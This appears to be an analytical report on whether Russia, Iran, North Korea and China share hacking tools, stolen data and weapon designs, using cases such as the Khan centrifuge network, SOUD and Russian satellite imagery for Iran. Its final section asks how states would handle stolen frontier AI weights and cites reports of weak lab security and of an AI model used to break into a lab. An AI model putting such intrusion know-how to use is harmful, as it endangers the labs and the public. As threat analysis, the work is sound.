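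Documents are the strongest kind of evidence, but these concern a company's sale of something other than a hacking tool. Protei's equipment works inside a network whose owner chose to install it. Unlike an exploit, it doesn't become less effective with use, so an Iranian censor can block a website without making the same equipment less useful in Russia. The reasons Smeets gives for withholding tools therefore barely apply, and the sale is poor evidence about whether Russia would share an exploit.

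*The Wall Street Journal* made a stronger claim in March 2023. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that Russia had given Iran surveillance systems, eavesdropping devices and lie detectors, and had probably also shared software for hacking the phones of dissidents and opponents. The sources were anonymous and not certain about the phone-hacking software. A sample of Russian phone-hacking code from an Iranian operation would be better evidence, but none is publicly known.

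### The Ukrainian allegations of 2026

The claims grew after Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In April, Balmforth and Irish reported on a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that was mostly about satellite images but also alleged that Russian and Iranian hackers were working together. Reuters could not confirm the assessment, and the Russian government denied the report the next day. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in persuading Washington that Moscow was helping Iran attack Americans.

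Some of the Ukrainian evidence came from Telegram. In March the Iranian front Handala and other groups warned of attacks on Israeli energy companies. At the same time, Russian groups published login details for control systems at critical facilities in Israel. The assessment named three Russian groups, Z-Pentest Alliance, NoName057(16) and DDoSia Project, but it counted one group twice, because DDoSia is NoName057(16)'s project for getting volunteers to flood websites with traffic.

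Posts that appear at the same time are the weakest kind of evidence. The login details might also have been old. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the pro-Iran groups as a loose mix that uses shared target lists and recycled data from earlier breaches. Still, Ukraine is not the only source to report contact between the hacktivists. According to Sherman, NoName057(16) claimed on 9 March to have flooded the websites of Israeli political parties and a defence contractor. Researchers at the security company Flashpoint said NoName057(16) had worked with Cyber Islamic Resistance, an umbrella group for pro-Iran hacktivists.

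The more serious allegation was that Iranian hackers had used techniques that they seemed to have obtained from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. But the only example Reuters gave was that two groups, Homeland Justice and Karmabelow80, had registered web addresses through ProfitServer, a hosting company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. If Karmabelow80 is Karma, as the name suggests, all the Iranian names in this part of the assessment belong to Void Manticore, the team behind Handala. Using a Russian hosting company doesn't connect anyone to the GRU, though Ukraine may have better evidence that it did not show to reporters.

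Shah and Sherman conclude that claims of Russian cyber support for Iran have "only a thin evidence base". They point out that coordination between hacktivists or criminals is not necessarily cooperation between their governments, even if a group has ties to an agency. Close cooperation between the two militaries' hackers would almost certainly need approval from senior officials, and open sources show no such approval. Shared servers may mean that one side has taken over the other's machines, as Turla did with Iranian ones. Given that history, they argue, neither government is likely to give the other its most sophisticated capabilities, because the other could use them against it. They also doubt that the reported activity gave either country a meaningful advantage in its war.

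They are right to be cautious about the published evidence, but the argument about hacktivists is weaker for Handala and NoName057(16). Handala is very probably a front for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. Sherman calls NoName057(16)'s link to the Russian state unclear, but American prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that an organisation founded on the Russian president's orders had helped to run it. If both are state fronts, their Telegram exchanges were contacts between people working for two governments, though that wouldn't show that anyone passed on a tool.

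Reuters also cited an unnamed security official or adviser from the region, who said that Russia appeared to be giving Iran cyber assistance. CSIS attributes the claims to the Ukrainian assessment and doesn't mention this second source. Outsiders can't tell whether the source's government had its own information or had heard it from Ukraine, so it's unclear how much the source adds to the evidence.

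The argument from distrust also has limits. Turla's takeover became public in 2019, before Russia came to rely on Iranian drones for its war in Ukraine. The takeover gives Russia and Iran a good reason to withhold their best implants from each other, but much less reason to withhold training, older tools or advice on a target they both want to attack.

### Contractors and training

The best case that cooperation is closer than CSIS allows comes largely from Sherman's own research on companies. Positive Technologies is a Russian security company that supports the FSB, and Sherman reports that it also helps the FSB and the GRU recruit hackers. It has reportedly found software flaws and written exploits for the FSB. In July 2024 Iran's government approved it, along with an Indian company and the Chinese company Sangfor, to watch for intrusions into Iranian systems under the supervision of a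 presidential office. Positive Technologies reportedly had staff in Iran that year. In April 2025 it joined a meeting at a Russian state university with Iran's National Cybersecurity Authority, where the two sides discussed joint research on protecting energy facilities.

Iranians have also attended cybersecurity events in Moscow. Ravin Academy is an Iranian company that, according to the US government, two members of the Ministry of Intelligence founded to train and recruit hackers. The United States sanctioned it in 2022. In 2024 it attended Positive Hack Days, a Moscow conference and hacking contest where Russian intelligence services look for recruits. The conference has many visitors, and nobody has reported what Ravin's staff did there, but few Iranian companies would be better placed to bring Russian methods back to the ministry. In July 2026 Iranian IT students attended a Positive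 Technologies camp in Moscow, according to Vedomosti's *Посол Ирана рассказал о сотрудничестве с Россией в сфере кибербезопасности* (2026).

Work of this kind could spread hacking tools even if neither government gave any away. American and Israeli hackers attack Iranian networks, and a company that monitors those networks may be able to record the hackers' code, as Buckeye probably did with an American exploit. Positive Technologies could then study the code for its customers in Moscow. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the chance to collect such code would give Russia a reason to offer Iran protection at a low price.

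Russia has also trained Iranians in military technology for decades. In September 2026 RFE/RL's *From Russia With Expertise* reported that Iranians at Russian universities often work on projects with military uses, and that some later join organisations linked to Iran's armed forces. Lautman (2026) summarises the findings in *New Investigation Reveals Russia Has Spent Decades Training Iran's Defense Specialists*. The investigators examined hundreds of joint scientific papers from the past decade and traced the careers of Iranians who had studied in Russia. The students' fields included missile and drone engines, electronic warfare, satellite navigation, nuclear research and AI. Nearly 10,000 Iranians studied in Russia in 2025, 42% more than two years earlier.

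Hacking isn't among the fields in Lautman's summary. The closest is GPS spoofing, which sends false signals to navigation receivers and relies on radio engineering rather than software flaws. The investigation is therefore only indirect evidence about hacking. It shows that Russia will teach Iranians sensitive skills, as Smeets's theory predicts for states that don't want to hand over finished weapons. If Russia teaches Iranians about missile engines, it might teach them to hack as well. But Iran already has capable hackers and may not need the lessons, and hacking skills, unlike missile engines, could be used to spy on Russia. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on the two countries' relations at Sciences Po in Paris, also thinks Iran wants the cooperation more than Russia does, according to ta3's *Iránski študenti si z Ruska nenesú len tituly* (2026).

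The most direct claim that Russians and Chinese teach Iranians hacking comes from the Iranian opposition figures who were Alhurra's sources for its report on Russian and Chinese advisers. They said that such specialists also train the Guards' cyber battalions, mostly in Iran but sometimes in Russia or China. They estimated that there are roughly 3,000 battalions, which would mean 300,000 people even at 100 per battalion. That is hard to believe, so their account deserves little weight.

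Russian and Iranian officials continue to meet, and their publicly reported talks concern cyber defence. On 12 August 2026 Press TV's *Iran, Russia discuss cybersecurity cooperation, protection of critical infrastructure* (2026) announced a new round of talks in Moscow. On 1 October Interfax's *РФ и Иран обсудили вопросы кибербезопасности и сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026), citing Iran's state news agency, reported a new round in very similar words. This may have been a second meeting or a late report of the first. Foreign ministry officials led both delegations. They discussed protecting infrastructure and communications networks, fighting cybercrime, training incident responders, and cooperating on AI infrastructure. The agenda is not evidence that the two countries plan to share exploits, but it doesn't rule that out, because officials would be unlikely to announce such plans.

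Together, the company contacts and Russia's record of teaching Iranians make some exchange of offensive know-how more likely than not. The evidence that Russia has supplied exploits or implants is much weaker and comes mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to two news organisations.

### Gamaredon and Lazarus on one server

The best-known claim about Russia and North Korea comes from *Alliances of convenience* (2025), by the security company Gen Digital. It involves Gamaredon, the FSB group that breaks into Ukrainian computers in large numbers. On 24 July 2025, Gen's system for tracking Gamaredon's command servers blocked an internet address. Four days later, Gen found that the same server was hosting InvisibleFerret, malware that researchers attribute to the North Korean group Lazarus. The files had the same folder layout as in an earlier Lazarus campaign that used fake job offers.

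Gen claimed "moderate confidence of operational collaboration" and said that, if confirmed, this would be the first known case between the two countries. But it acknowledged that the address might belong to a proxy or VPN, which many unrelated customers can use. It could not tell whether Lazarus had used a server that Gamaredon controlled or both had used the same service. It did not report either group using the other's malware. The groups therefore shared at most a server, and one may have rented it after the other gave it up.

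The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how often such an overlap would occur by accident, which Bayes' rule makes easy to see. The rule updates a starting probability by comparing how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst initially gives a 1% probability that the groups cooperate. If they do, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will see an overlap like this one. The figure isn't higher because careful partners would use separate servers. If groups that don't cooperate would produce such an overlap 2% of the time, the probability of cooperation becomes

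(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 9%

If accidents were rarer, at 0.1%, the result would be about 67%. The same evidence can therefore make cooperation either unlikely or the better explanation, depending on the accident rate, which nobody has measured.

The result also depends on the starting probability, and 1% may be too low. North Korea has sent soldiers to fight for Russia, and the two countries signed a mutual defense treaty in 2024. The table shows the result for an analyst who starts at 5%.

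| Probability of cooperation before the evidence | After it, if accidental overlaps have a 2% chance | After it, if they have a 0.1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 67% |
| 5% | 34% | 91% |

A simple calculation shows where the 2% or 0.1% might come from. Suppose Gamaredon uses 500 servers over some period and the North Koreans use 200, and both choose at random from 5 million. The chance that they share at least one is about 2%. If they choose from 100 million, it is 0.1%. Real hackers favour cheap hosting companies that ask few questions, which makes the pool smaller and accidental overlaps more likely, and a shared VPN would raise the chance further. But most accidental overlaps would be more than four days apart, so the short gap is evidence for cooperation.

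Gen's moderate confidence seems too high, because it is justified only if the accident rate is close to the lower figure, and Gen published no estimate of that rate. If a second, independent overlap turned up on another server, the cautious analyst would go from 9% to about 50%, even with the higher accident rate.

### North Korea's Russian internet addresses

There is much more evidence that North Korean hackers use Russian networks. Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations* (2025) describes a group called Void Dokkaebi, which steals cryptocurrency from programmers by offering them fake jobs. The group's malware includes InvisibleFerret, the program Gen found on the Gamaredon server. The group hides behind several layers of VPNs, proxies and rented servers, but Trend Micro repeatedly found the same few ranges of Russian IP addresses behind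 them, most of them assigned to organisations in Khasan, a town one mile from the North Korean border, and in the city of Khabarovsk.

These ranges belong to TransTelecom, a Russian company that has provided North Korea with a second connection to the outside internet since 2017. One range dates from that year, and others were registered in 2023 and 2024. Trend Micro also found that people connected to North Korean operations were working from China, Russia and Pakistan, among other places.

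In Smeets's terms, Russia is providing infrastructure. It loses almost nothing by this, because North Korean use of an address in Khasan doesn't make any Russian tool less effective. The connection may also be an ordinary commercial service, sold to a neighbour by people who don't ask how it is used. Trend Micro considers intentional cooperation or shared infrastructure between North Korea and Russian entities plausible, with "low to medium confidence", which seems fair. Russian officials could probably find out what happens on these addresses if they wanted to, so the arrangement looks most like what Maurer calls sanctioning, in which a state tolerates hackers it could stop.

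Some of the group's targets might interest Moscow. In December 2024 one of its fake companies advertised for Ukrainian programmers. Trend Micro, which has also seen the group target energy companies, suggests that the hackers might hand access to such targets to teams that specialise in spying. But the fake company also sought staff in the United States, Germany and Ecuador, and the group's search for cryptocurrency is enough to explain all these advertisements without any Russian request.

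The Russian addresses are also relevant to Gen's finding. The North Koreans who use InvisibleFerret rent many servers around the world, so they are more likely than most groups to happen to rent one that Gamaredon has used.

### China and the other pairs

China's hackers have some of the most widely shared private tools in the world, but researchers have only documented Chinese groups sharing them with each other. Confirmed cooperation between hackers from different countries is rare everywhere, and Gen Digital's examples, Stuxnet and Regin, don't involve China.

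The links between China and the other three are looser. Iran approved the Chinese company Sangfor to monitor Iranian systems in the same decision as Positive Technologies, but that work is commercial and defensive. China's main contribution to North Korean hacking is a place to work from. Chosun Expo, the front company that employed Park Jin Hyok, had an office in China, and Trend Micro found signs of North Korean hackers working there. Chinese authorities may tolerate this or may not look closely. As for Russia, the Coruna iPhone hacking kit turned up with criminals operating from China, not with a Chinese agency.

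Iran and North Korea signed a science and technology agreement in 2012, and commentators have often suspected that it covers hacking. Like the Russian–Iranian treaties, the agreement permits cooperation but is not evidence that any took place.

The lack of known cases involving China is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because researchers use tools to help identify hacking groups. An analyst who finds ShadowPad in a network will usually look first for a group aligned with China. If China gave ShadowPad to an Iranian team, and the team used it from new servers, researchers might report a new Chinese group and never consider Iran. Leaked files avoid this problem. Those from i-Soon show little sign of trade with foreign partners, but they cover only one company.

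### How the four spy on each other

There is far better public evidence that these governments hack each other than that they share hacking tools. Turla's use of Iranian servers is one case. In August 2023 SentinelLabs reported that North Korean hackers had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker. They had compromised its email server, and SentinelLabs also found a backdoor linked to Lazarus on its systems. The company discovered the intrusion in May 2022. Russia and North Korea signed their defence treaty two years later, so the spying evidently did not prevent closer military ties.

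Chinese hackers have targeted Russia too. In October 2025 Symantec reported that a Chinese group it calls Jewelbug had been inside the network of a Russian IT service provider from January to May that year. The group reached the systems that stored and built the company's software, which could have let it attack the company's customers. In June 2025 *The New York Times* had reported that groups linked to China had repeatedly hacked Russian companies and government agencies since 2022, apparently looking for military secrets.

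The same newspaper also reported on an undated, eight-page internal FSB paper that a cybercrime group had obtained. The paper calls China "the enemy" and warns that Chinese intelligence is trying to recruit Russian officials and scientists and to get hold of military technology, including what Russia has learned from fighting in Ukraine. The newspaper showed the paper to six Western intelligence agencies, and all of them judged it authentic. It is the job of counter-intelligence officers to suspect foreigners, so the paper's tone may be harsher than Russian policy. Even so, the FSB is one of the Russian services that would help decide whether to share hacking tools with Beijing.

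A state can share tools with a partner it spies on, but the Five Eyes shared Regin among themselves and apparently used it against Belgium, a NATO ally outside their group. Russia, Iran, North Korea and China have no such group, and each has reason to think that the others are already in its networks. If one gave another an implant, the recipient's defenders could use it to find the giver's spying. That risk is high for a tool still in use against the recipient, and close to zero for training, internet connections and surveillance equipment, the kinds of help for which there is the most evidence.

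## Do states pass on stolen data and stolen designs?

A partner's careless use can ruin an exploit, but stolen information is usually more durable. If an intelligence service steals a rival's personnel files and gives an ally a copy, its own copy remains as useful as before. In the second section's model, *T₂* is about the same as *T₁*, so the owner mainly has to weigh the return against the blame.

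The bigger danger is that sharing may expose the source. If the recipient arrests a spy named in a stolen file, the victim learns that somebody has been reading its files and may then find the intruder or the informant. The state that stole the file can lower this risk by passing on a conclusion without the document behind it, but the recipient then has to take the conclusion on trust. Sharing also means the state no longer has the information to itself, which matters most for weapon designs because an ally who receives one may later become an enemy.

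Information also stays useful for different lengths of time. A ship's position is soon out of date, but a personnel file can identify a spy for decades, and a centrifuge design from the 1970s still works if it is built properly. Knowledge of how an enemy communicates in secret is more like an exploit, because it loses its value once the enemy notices and changes its system.

### The Soviet bloc's shared files

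The collapse of the communist governments let historians study one large sharing arrangement. SOUD, the Russian abbreviation for the System of Joint Acquisition of Enemy Data, was a database of foreigners whom the communist security services considered hostile. Katzounov traces its history through Bulgarian archives in *Bulgaria's Participation in the System of Joint Acquisition of Enemy Data (SOUD)*. Moscow proposed the system in November 1975, ministers signed the agreement two years later, and the system began operating regularly in early 1981. Nine states eventually took part, including Cuba, Mongolia and Vietnam.

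The Bundesregierung's *System der vereinigten Erfassung von Informationen über den Gegner (SOUD)*, a German parliamentary paper, links the system to security for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. The Games may have added urgency, but the system began operating regularly only after they ended.

A service that supplied data to SOUD, the data system shared by the Soviet Union and its allies, could choose how that data was released. Under one setting, SOUD gave everything it held on a person to any member that asked. Under another, it also told the supplier about the request. Under the strictest, it released nothing and referred the request to the supplier, which could decide whether to answer. In 1984 and 1985, three Bulgarian directorates mostly chose the first setting, but asked to be told about requests for about a third of their entries.

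Moscow had the stronger position. The KGB, the Soviet security service, housed the central computer, paid for the system and kept the only copy of the treaty. A query from Sofia would also have shown the KGB which foreigners interested the Bulgarians. The Bulgarians contributed slowly at first. They had promised 2,000 forms a year but had sent only 200 by May 1980, and the Soviets complained. They also made only seven requests in the first months of 1981, though they had expected to make about 320 a month.

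Bulgaria received data from SOUD as well as supplying it. By May 1991 it had used the system to check about 17,500 people and found matches for 1,100 of them, or roughly 6%. It had also received a list of some 17,000 people in "particularly dangerous" categories, mostly suspected terrorists. It had supplied the records of about 17,000 of the more than 260,000 people on file. Katzounov concludes that the Soviet Union had the greatest interest in SOUD, and notes that the data stayed in KGB databases after the alliance broke up.

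The bloc also pooled stolen Western technology. Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin's *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), based on Mitrokhin's notes from KGB files, reports that just over half the scientific and technical intelligence that the responsible KGB directorate acquired in 1980 came from allied services, chiefly those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. That year may have been unusual. The allies' large share reflected a political relationship in which, according to the Wilson Center, East Germany's Stasi never overcame its subordination to the Soviet service.

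East Germany kept some of the benefit of its industrial spying. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched the Stasi's records of incoming information to productivity in each industry. They estimated that without the spying, the average productivity gap between West and East Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. The gains were greatest in industries already close to the West German level, which suggests that a stolen design helps most when the recipient could almost have produced it without help.

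Moscow didn't share everything in return. It stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries but kept the warheads in Soviet custody. It had built its own first bomb partly with information from spies in the American programme, but it gave no Warsaw Pact ally a bomb design. The Soviets evidently thought the danger of an ally having the bomb outweighed anything the ally could offer for it.

### Iran, China and the CIA's secret websites

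Yahoo News reported in November 2018 that the CIA had communicated with some informants through ordinary-looking websites about subjects such as sport or the weather in the years around 2010, and that Iran had found one of the sites and used Google to look for others with similar features. A similar system failed in China at about the same time, but according to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018), it was unclear whether the two governments had collaborated.

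The two Yahoo reporters, Zach Dorfman and Jenna McLaughlin, who had interviewed eleven former American officials, gave more detail on the podcast Darknet Diaries. McLaughlin said their sources told them that Iran passed the information to both Russia and China. Dorfman was more cautious, saying the officials' consensus seemed to be that Iran found the system first, through a double agent, and "may have passed some of that information" to China. He also recalled that a senior Iranian counter-intelligence official had visited China around then, or possibly the other way round. He stressed that the officials themselves had only partial evidence.

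Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) quoted a former official as saying there were "strong indications" that China had shared its findings with Russia. NBC News had earlier reported that American officials suspected the same. The former official also confirmed part of NBC's account, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

China had other ways to find the network. Foreign Policy's sources said a temporary system for new informants was wrongly connected to the main one, and a former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, was allegedly selling secrets to Beijing. Chinese intelligence might also have seized an informant's computer or noticed unusual internet traffic. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws* (2022) showed that finding the network took little information. Starting from one website and public records, the Canadian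 researchers identified 885 sites that they attributed to the CIA with high confidence.

This finding makes an Iranian tip less necessary, but it also shows that a small tip would have been enough. Iran could have given China one web address and said what to look for. This would leave no trace on anyone's computers, and the only likely evidence would be an intercepted conversation or a witness.

The timing is weak evidence against early sharing. China's arrests began in late 2010, and Iran announced the capture of 30 alleged CIA spies in May 2011. If Iran told China before that announcement, it risked alerting the CIA while its own operation was still running. By Smeets's reasoning, we would expect Iran to use the information first and share it afterwards. But the system was in use around the world, so each government could gain by watching American informants in the other's region.

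Together, the accounts make an exchange between Iran and China plausible, but not much more likely than separate discovery. Spies can also be exposed without a traitor or a foreign partner. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that American officials came to believe China had identified undercover officers by combining stolen travel, health and personnel records.

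### Captured weapons

Russia's transfers to Iran in 2022 and 2023 are somewhat better sourced. *Russia Has Been Sending Some US-provided Weapons Captured in Ukraine to Iran* (Bertrand, 2023) cited four people familiar with the matter. They said Western officials had seen several cases in which Russian forces captured shoulder-fired weapons, including Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft systems. In many of those cases, they said, Russia had flown the equipment to Iran, where the US expected engineers to try to copy it.

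Passing on a captured missile also passes on its design. Russia could give some missiles away and keep others, and it had no secret source to protect, because Ukraine already knew the missiles were lost. But copying can take years. Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, and a drone based on it entered Israeli airspace in 2018. Iran also copied the American TOW anti-tank missile. A copied Javelin would be no use to Russia in the short term, so the transfers look more like payment than an attempt to get copies.

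19FortyFive reports that Moscow may have wanted to give Iran a reason to keep supporting Russia's war. Espreso's *Russia sends some US-provided weapons captured in Ukraine to Iran* reports that Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, said Russia was offering Iran "unprecedented defense cooperation" in return for its help in Ukraine.

### Satellite images and targets in 2026

In the 2026 war, Russia allegedly gave Iran information that could help it hit American forces directly. According to a Ukrainian assessment seen by Balmforth and Irish, Russian satellites made at least 24 surveys of 46 sites in 11 Middle Eastern countries between 21 and 31 March. The assessment also said that Iran struck military bases and headquarters within days of a survey, and that the two countries exchanged images through a permanent communications channel.

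Its main example was Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. A Russian satellite reportedly photographed the base days before Iran struck it on 27 March and hit an American E-3 radar aircraft. The satellite reportedly photographed the base again on 28 March to check the damage. Reuters couldn't confirm the assessment, but a Western military source and a regional security source said their own intelligence also showed that Russia had shared images with Iran. The regional source also confirmed the Prince Sultan case.

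More officials made similar claims later. In September, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* summarised a CNN report in which two US officials said that Russian satellites might have passed information to Tehran. The Yeshiva World's *Russia Aids Iran* cites an NBC report in which an American and a European official said Russia was also supplying signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and radar emissions. Sharing signals intelligence would be more sensitive than sharing photographs, because it can show Iran what Russia is able to intercept.

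El Deeb and Magdy (2026), in *Russian satellites help Iran's allies strike Saudi, say data and officials*, reported for the Associated Press that the Houthis and other Iranian allies had benefited from Russian intelligence. They cited three officials, including a Saudi and a senior Houthi, and a private analyst. Iranian advisers in the field reportedly analysed the material and passed it on. If the account is right, Russia gave intelligence to Iran, which then gave it to armed groups in Yemen and Iraq. The account doesn't establish whether Russia approved the second transfer.

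The accompanying satellite data are less persuasive than they look. AURORAH, a Geneva company, examined 40 missile and drone attacks on Saudi Arabia between 1 July and 19 October and found Russian satellites overhead before and after every one, which its founder called a "100 per cent match". But the company tracked 72 satellites and intercepted no transfer of intelligence, according to OAF Nation's *Russian Satellites Linked to Iran Attacks* (2026).

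By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a match in 40 out of 40 cases. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day and crosses the latitude of central Saudi Arabia up to 30 times. That circle of latitude is about 36,600 kilometres long, so the satellite passes within 100 kilometres of any given place on it about once every six days. Together, 72 such satellites would make roughly 12 passes a day over any Saudi site, whether or not anyone planned to attack it. Comparing the attacked sites with similar ones that nobody attacked would be more informative, as would showing that Russia had moved satellites or ordered extra images.

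The case therefore depends on what officials have said. They come from several governments, some with different interests, and one belonged to the side that received the help. CSIS, which found the evidence for Russian hacking support thin, accepts that Russia shared satellite images. Russia probably shared images with Iran, and it is somewhat less certain that some of this material was passed to the Houthis.

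According to L'Orient Today's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* (2026), leaked Iranian military documents show that Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a satellite in late 2024 from the Chinese company that had built and launched it. Iranian commanders then used it to photograph American bases before and after strikes in March 2026. The purchase doesn't show that Chinese intelligence chose any targets.

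### Data stolen by Iran's hackers

No public case shows Hezbollah, the Houthis or another proxy using data that Iranian hackers had stolen. The closest cases are the UN peacekeepers' files that Israel accused Iran of stealing and the Houthi attack on a ship that AWS reported Iran had searched for, but the evidence for both is weak. AWS also reported that Iran had access to hacked security cameras in Jerusalem shortly before missile strikes in June 2025, but Iran was collecting that information for its own attack.

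Even if a militia had such data, it might not have received it directly from Iran. Handala and similar fronts publish much of what they steal, so Hezbollah could download a list of Israeli soldiers from Telegram. Iran would have reason to deliver data privately only if it wanted to keep that data secret.

### How the Khan network sold a stolen centrifuge

The longest well-documented chain of transfers began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he joined a Dutch firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium at a plant in Almelo in the Netherlands. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at the plant, where he helped translate secret German centrifuge documents. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with knowledge of the designs and the companies that supplied the parts.

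Khan took over Pakistan's enrichment effort in 1976. His engineers still had to buy special metals, pumps and electronics in Europe, and their first machine, the P-1, was unreliable. They enriched a little uranium in 1978, and Pakistan could probably enrich enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s, roughly ten years after Khan came home. Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998.

Pakistan may have traded the stolen technology to China for help with building a nuclear weapon. In accounts that *The Washington Post* published in 2009, Khan wrote that China had given Pakistan drawings of a nuclear weapon and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, and that Pakistan had helped China build a centrifuge plant. Khan's accounts may be unreliable because he wanted to show that he had served his government, but American officials had already suspected in 1983 that China was helping with the weapon design.

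From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of middlemen sold the technology abroad. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear agency, reconstructed most of the sales to Iran and Libya from documents, interviews and the equipment. The main source on the sales to North Korea is the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president.

| Buyer | What it received | What it could do with it |
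| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | P-1 drawings and sample parts in 1987; parts for about 500 P-1 machines and drawings of the newer P-2 in the mid-1990s | Enriched uranium with a group of 164 machines in 2006, 19 years after the first deal |
| Libya | 20 complete P-1 machines and most parts for 200 more in 1997; two P-2 machines in 2000; a weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002 | Ran small tests but, by its own account, never enriched uranium; gave up the programme in December 2003 |
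| North Korea | Nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 machines, plus coaching, around the late 1990s | Showed an American scientist a plant in 2010 that its hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges |

The same designs led to very different results. Iran had engineers and patience, but many of the parts it bought were poor, and it had to learn to make its own. The machines that Stuxnet damaged at Natanz were based on the P-1 centrifuge. North Korea already had nuclear reactors and a weapons programme, and by 2010 it apparently had a working centrifuge industry.

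Libya tried to buy a whole nuclear weapons programme. It ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges and by common estimates spent around $100 million. In October 2003 American and British pressure led to the interception of a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Two months later Libya renounced its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the bomb design it had acquired. The documents, some in Chinese, described a bomb matching one China had tested in 1966. Some drawings were missing, and Libyan officials told the IAEA that nobody in their programme was competent to evaluate the design.

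How much Pakistan's government knew is still disputed. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television and took the blame himself, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later said that the government had made him confess. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly, so neither version has been properly tested.

Pakistani officials seem more likely to have known about Khan's sales to North Korea than about those to Iran or Libya. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles at the time, and Khan's own laboratory adapted them. Musharraf said that Pakistan had paid cash for the missiles and that Khan had supplied the centrifuges on his own. It's hard to believe that nobody in the military noticed, since the army guarded the laboratory and managed much of the missile trade. Some generals favoured closer ties with Iran, but no public document shows that the government approved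 the sales to it. The sales to Libya look the most private, because much of the manufacturing was in Malaysia, Turkey and Europe. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001, but Libya received the weapon design after that.

The network also kept digital copies. Swiss investigators found electronic drawings of a smaller, more advanced warhead on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed files from the case, but it could not know whether other copies existed. Pakistan could stop Khan from working, but that would not recover any remaining copies.

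### Debts, enemies and money

Debt is a good explanation for the transfers between Russia and Iran. Iran had supplied drones when Russia badly needed them, and Russia could spare captured missiles and satellite images. Pakistan's reported deal with China was closer to barter, since each had something the other lacked, but the two countries also shared an enemy in India.

A common enemy matters most when information goes out of date quickly. Russia gained nothing by keeping a photograph of an American base secret if it did not intend to attack the base itself. According to The Jerusalem Post, Nawaf Obaid, the Saudi expert who founded AURORAH, called Russia's help "payback" for American assistance to Ukraine. If Iran did tell China about the CIA's websites, hostility to American spying would be enough to explain it. Domino Theory's *From Stuxnet to Operation Epic Fury* describes the two countries'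 intelligence relationship as opportunistic, with no known formal arrangement, so one useful exchange need not lead to another.

SOUD depended on Moscow's ability to press its allies to contribute, not just on a shared enemy. Even so, Bulgaria at first contributed only a tenth of what it had promised. States in a looser partnership would probably find it harder to pool data on this scale.

Money is the best explanation for Khan's sales to Libya, and his position let him make them. He controlled the laboratory's designs, knew the suppliers and had enough prestige at home to avoid close supervision. i-Soon, the Chinese hacking contractor, was in a similar position with its stolen data. In both cases, whoever held the copy had more to gain from another sale than the government did. A state's caution is therefore a poor guide to whether its stolen files will be passed on if its employees or contractors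 can copy them.

### Sharing that outsiders never see

These cases are a biased sample. Outsiders know the details of SOUD because the governments behind it fell, and the details of Khan's Libyan sales because Libya changed sides. They learned about the CIA's websites because informants died and former officials talked. Two governments that quietly exchange files and stay friendly may leave no public evidence.

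Refusals are just as easy to miss. Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb in 1957 and refused to deliver it in 1959. Historians know this because the two countries quarrelled in public. Romania stayed out of SOUD, and *NKVD/KGB Activities and its Cooperation* includes a study by Georg Herbstritt of the cooperation that the Romanian security service and the Stasi refused each other. If such refusals are common, many are missing from the public record.

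In October 1990, a middleman claiming to speak for Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help building the bomb, according to Iraqi documents that inspectors obtained in 1995. Iraqi intelligence suspected a trap and asked for samples, and the Gulf War ended the discussion. Pakistan called the story false, and the IAEA could not determine who was behind the offer. The approach would probably have stayed secret if Iraq had not lost the war and been forced to open its files.

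## Would a state treat stolen AI weights like a hacking tool?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, and so none of a state passing them to an ally or proxy. Any prediction of how a state would handle stolen weights has to be based on the tools and designs that states have shared.

Evidence suggests that a theft could succeed. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story about security assessments of the two leading American laboratories. The assessments put both at or below level 3 on a five-level scale, from the research institute RAND, of how well a developer protects its weights. Level 3 should keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security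 Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reuters could not verify the story, and that Anthropic said RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The weakness against government hackers hardly seems in dispute, though, since in August Anthropic itself had described such hackers with new zero-days as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no other frontier developer did better.

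Less powerful attackers have got into these companies too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. An attacker who gets into a company may still not reach its weights, which the company may guard much more closely than its other systems.

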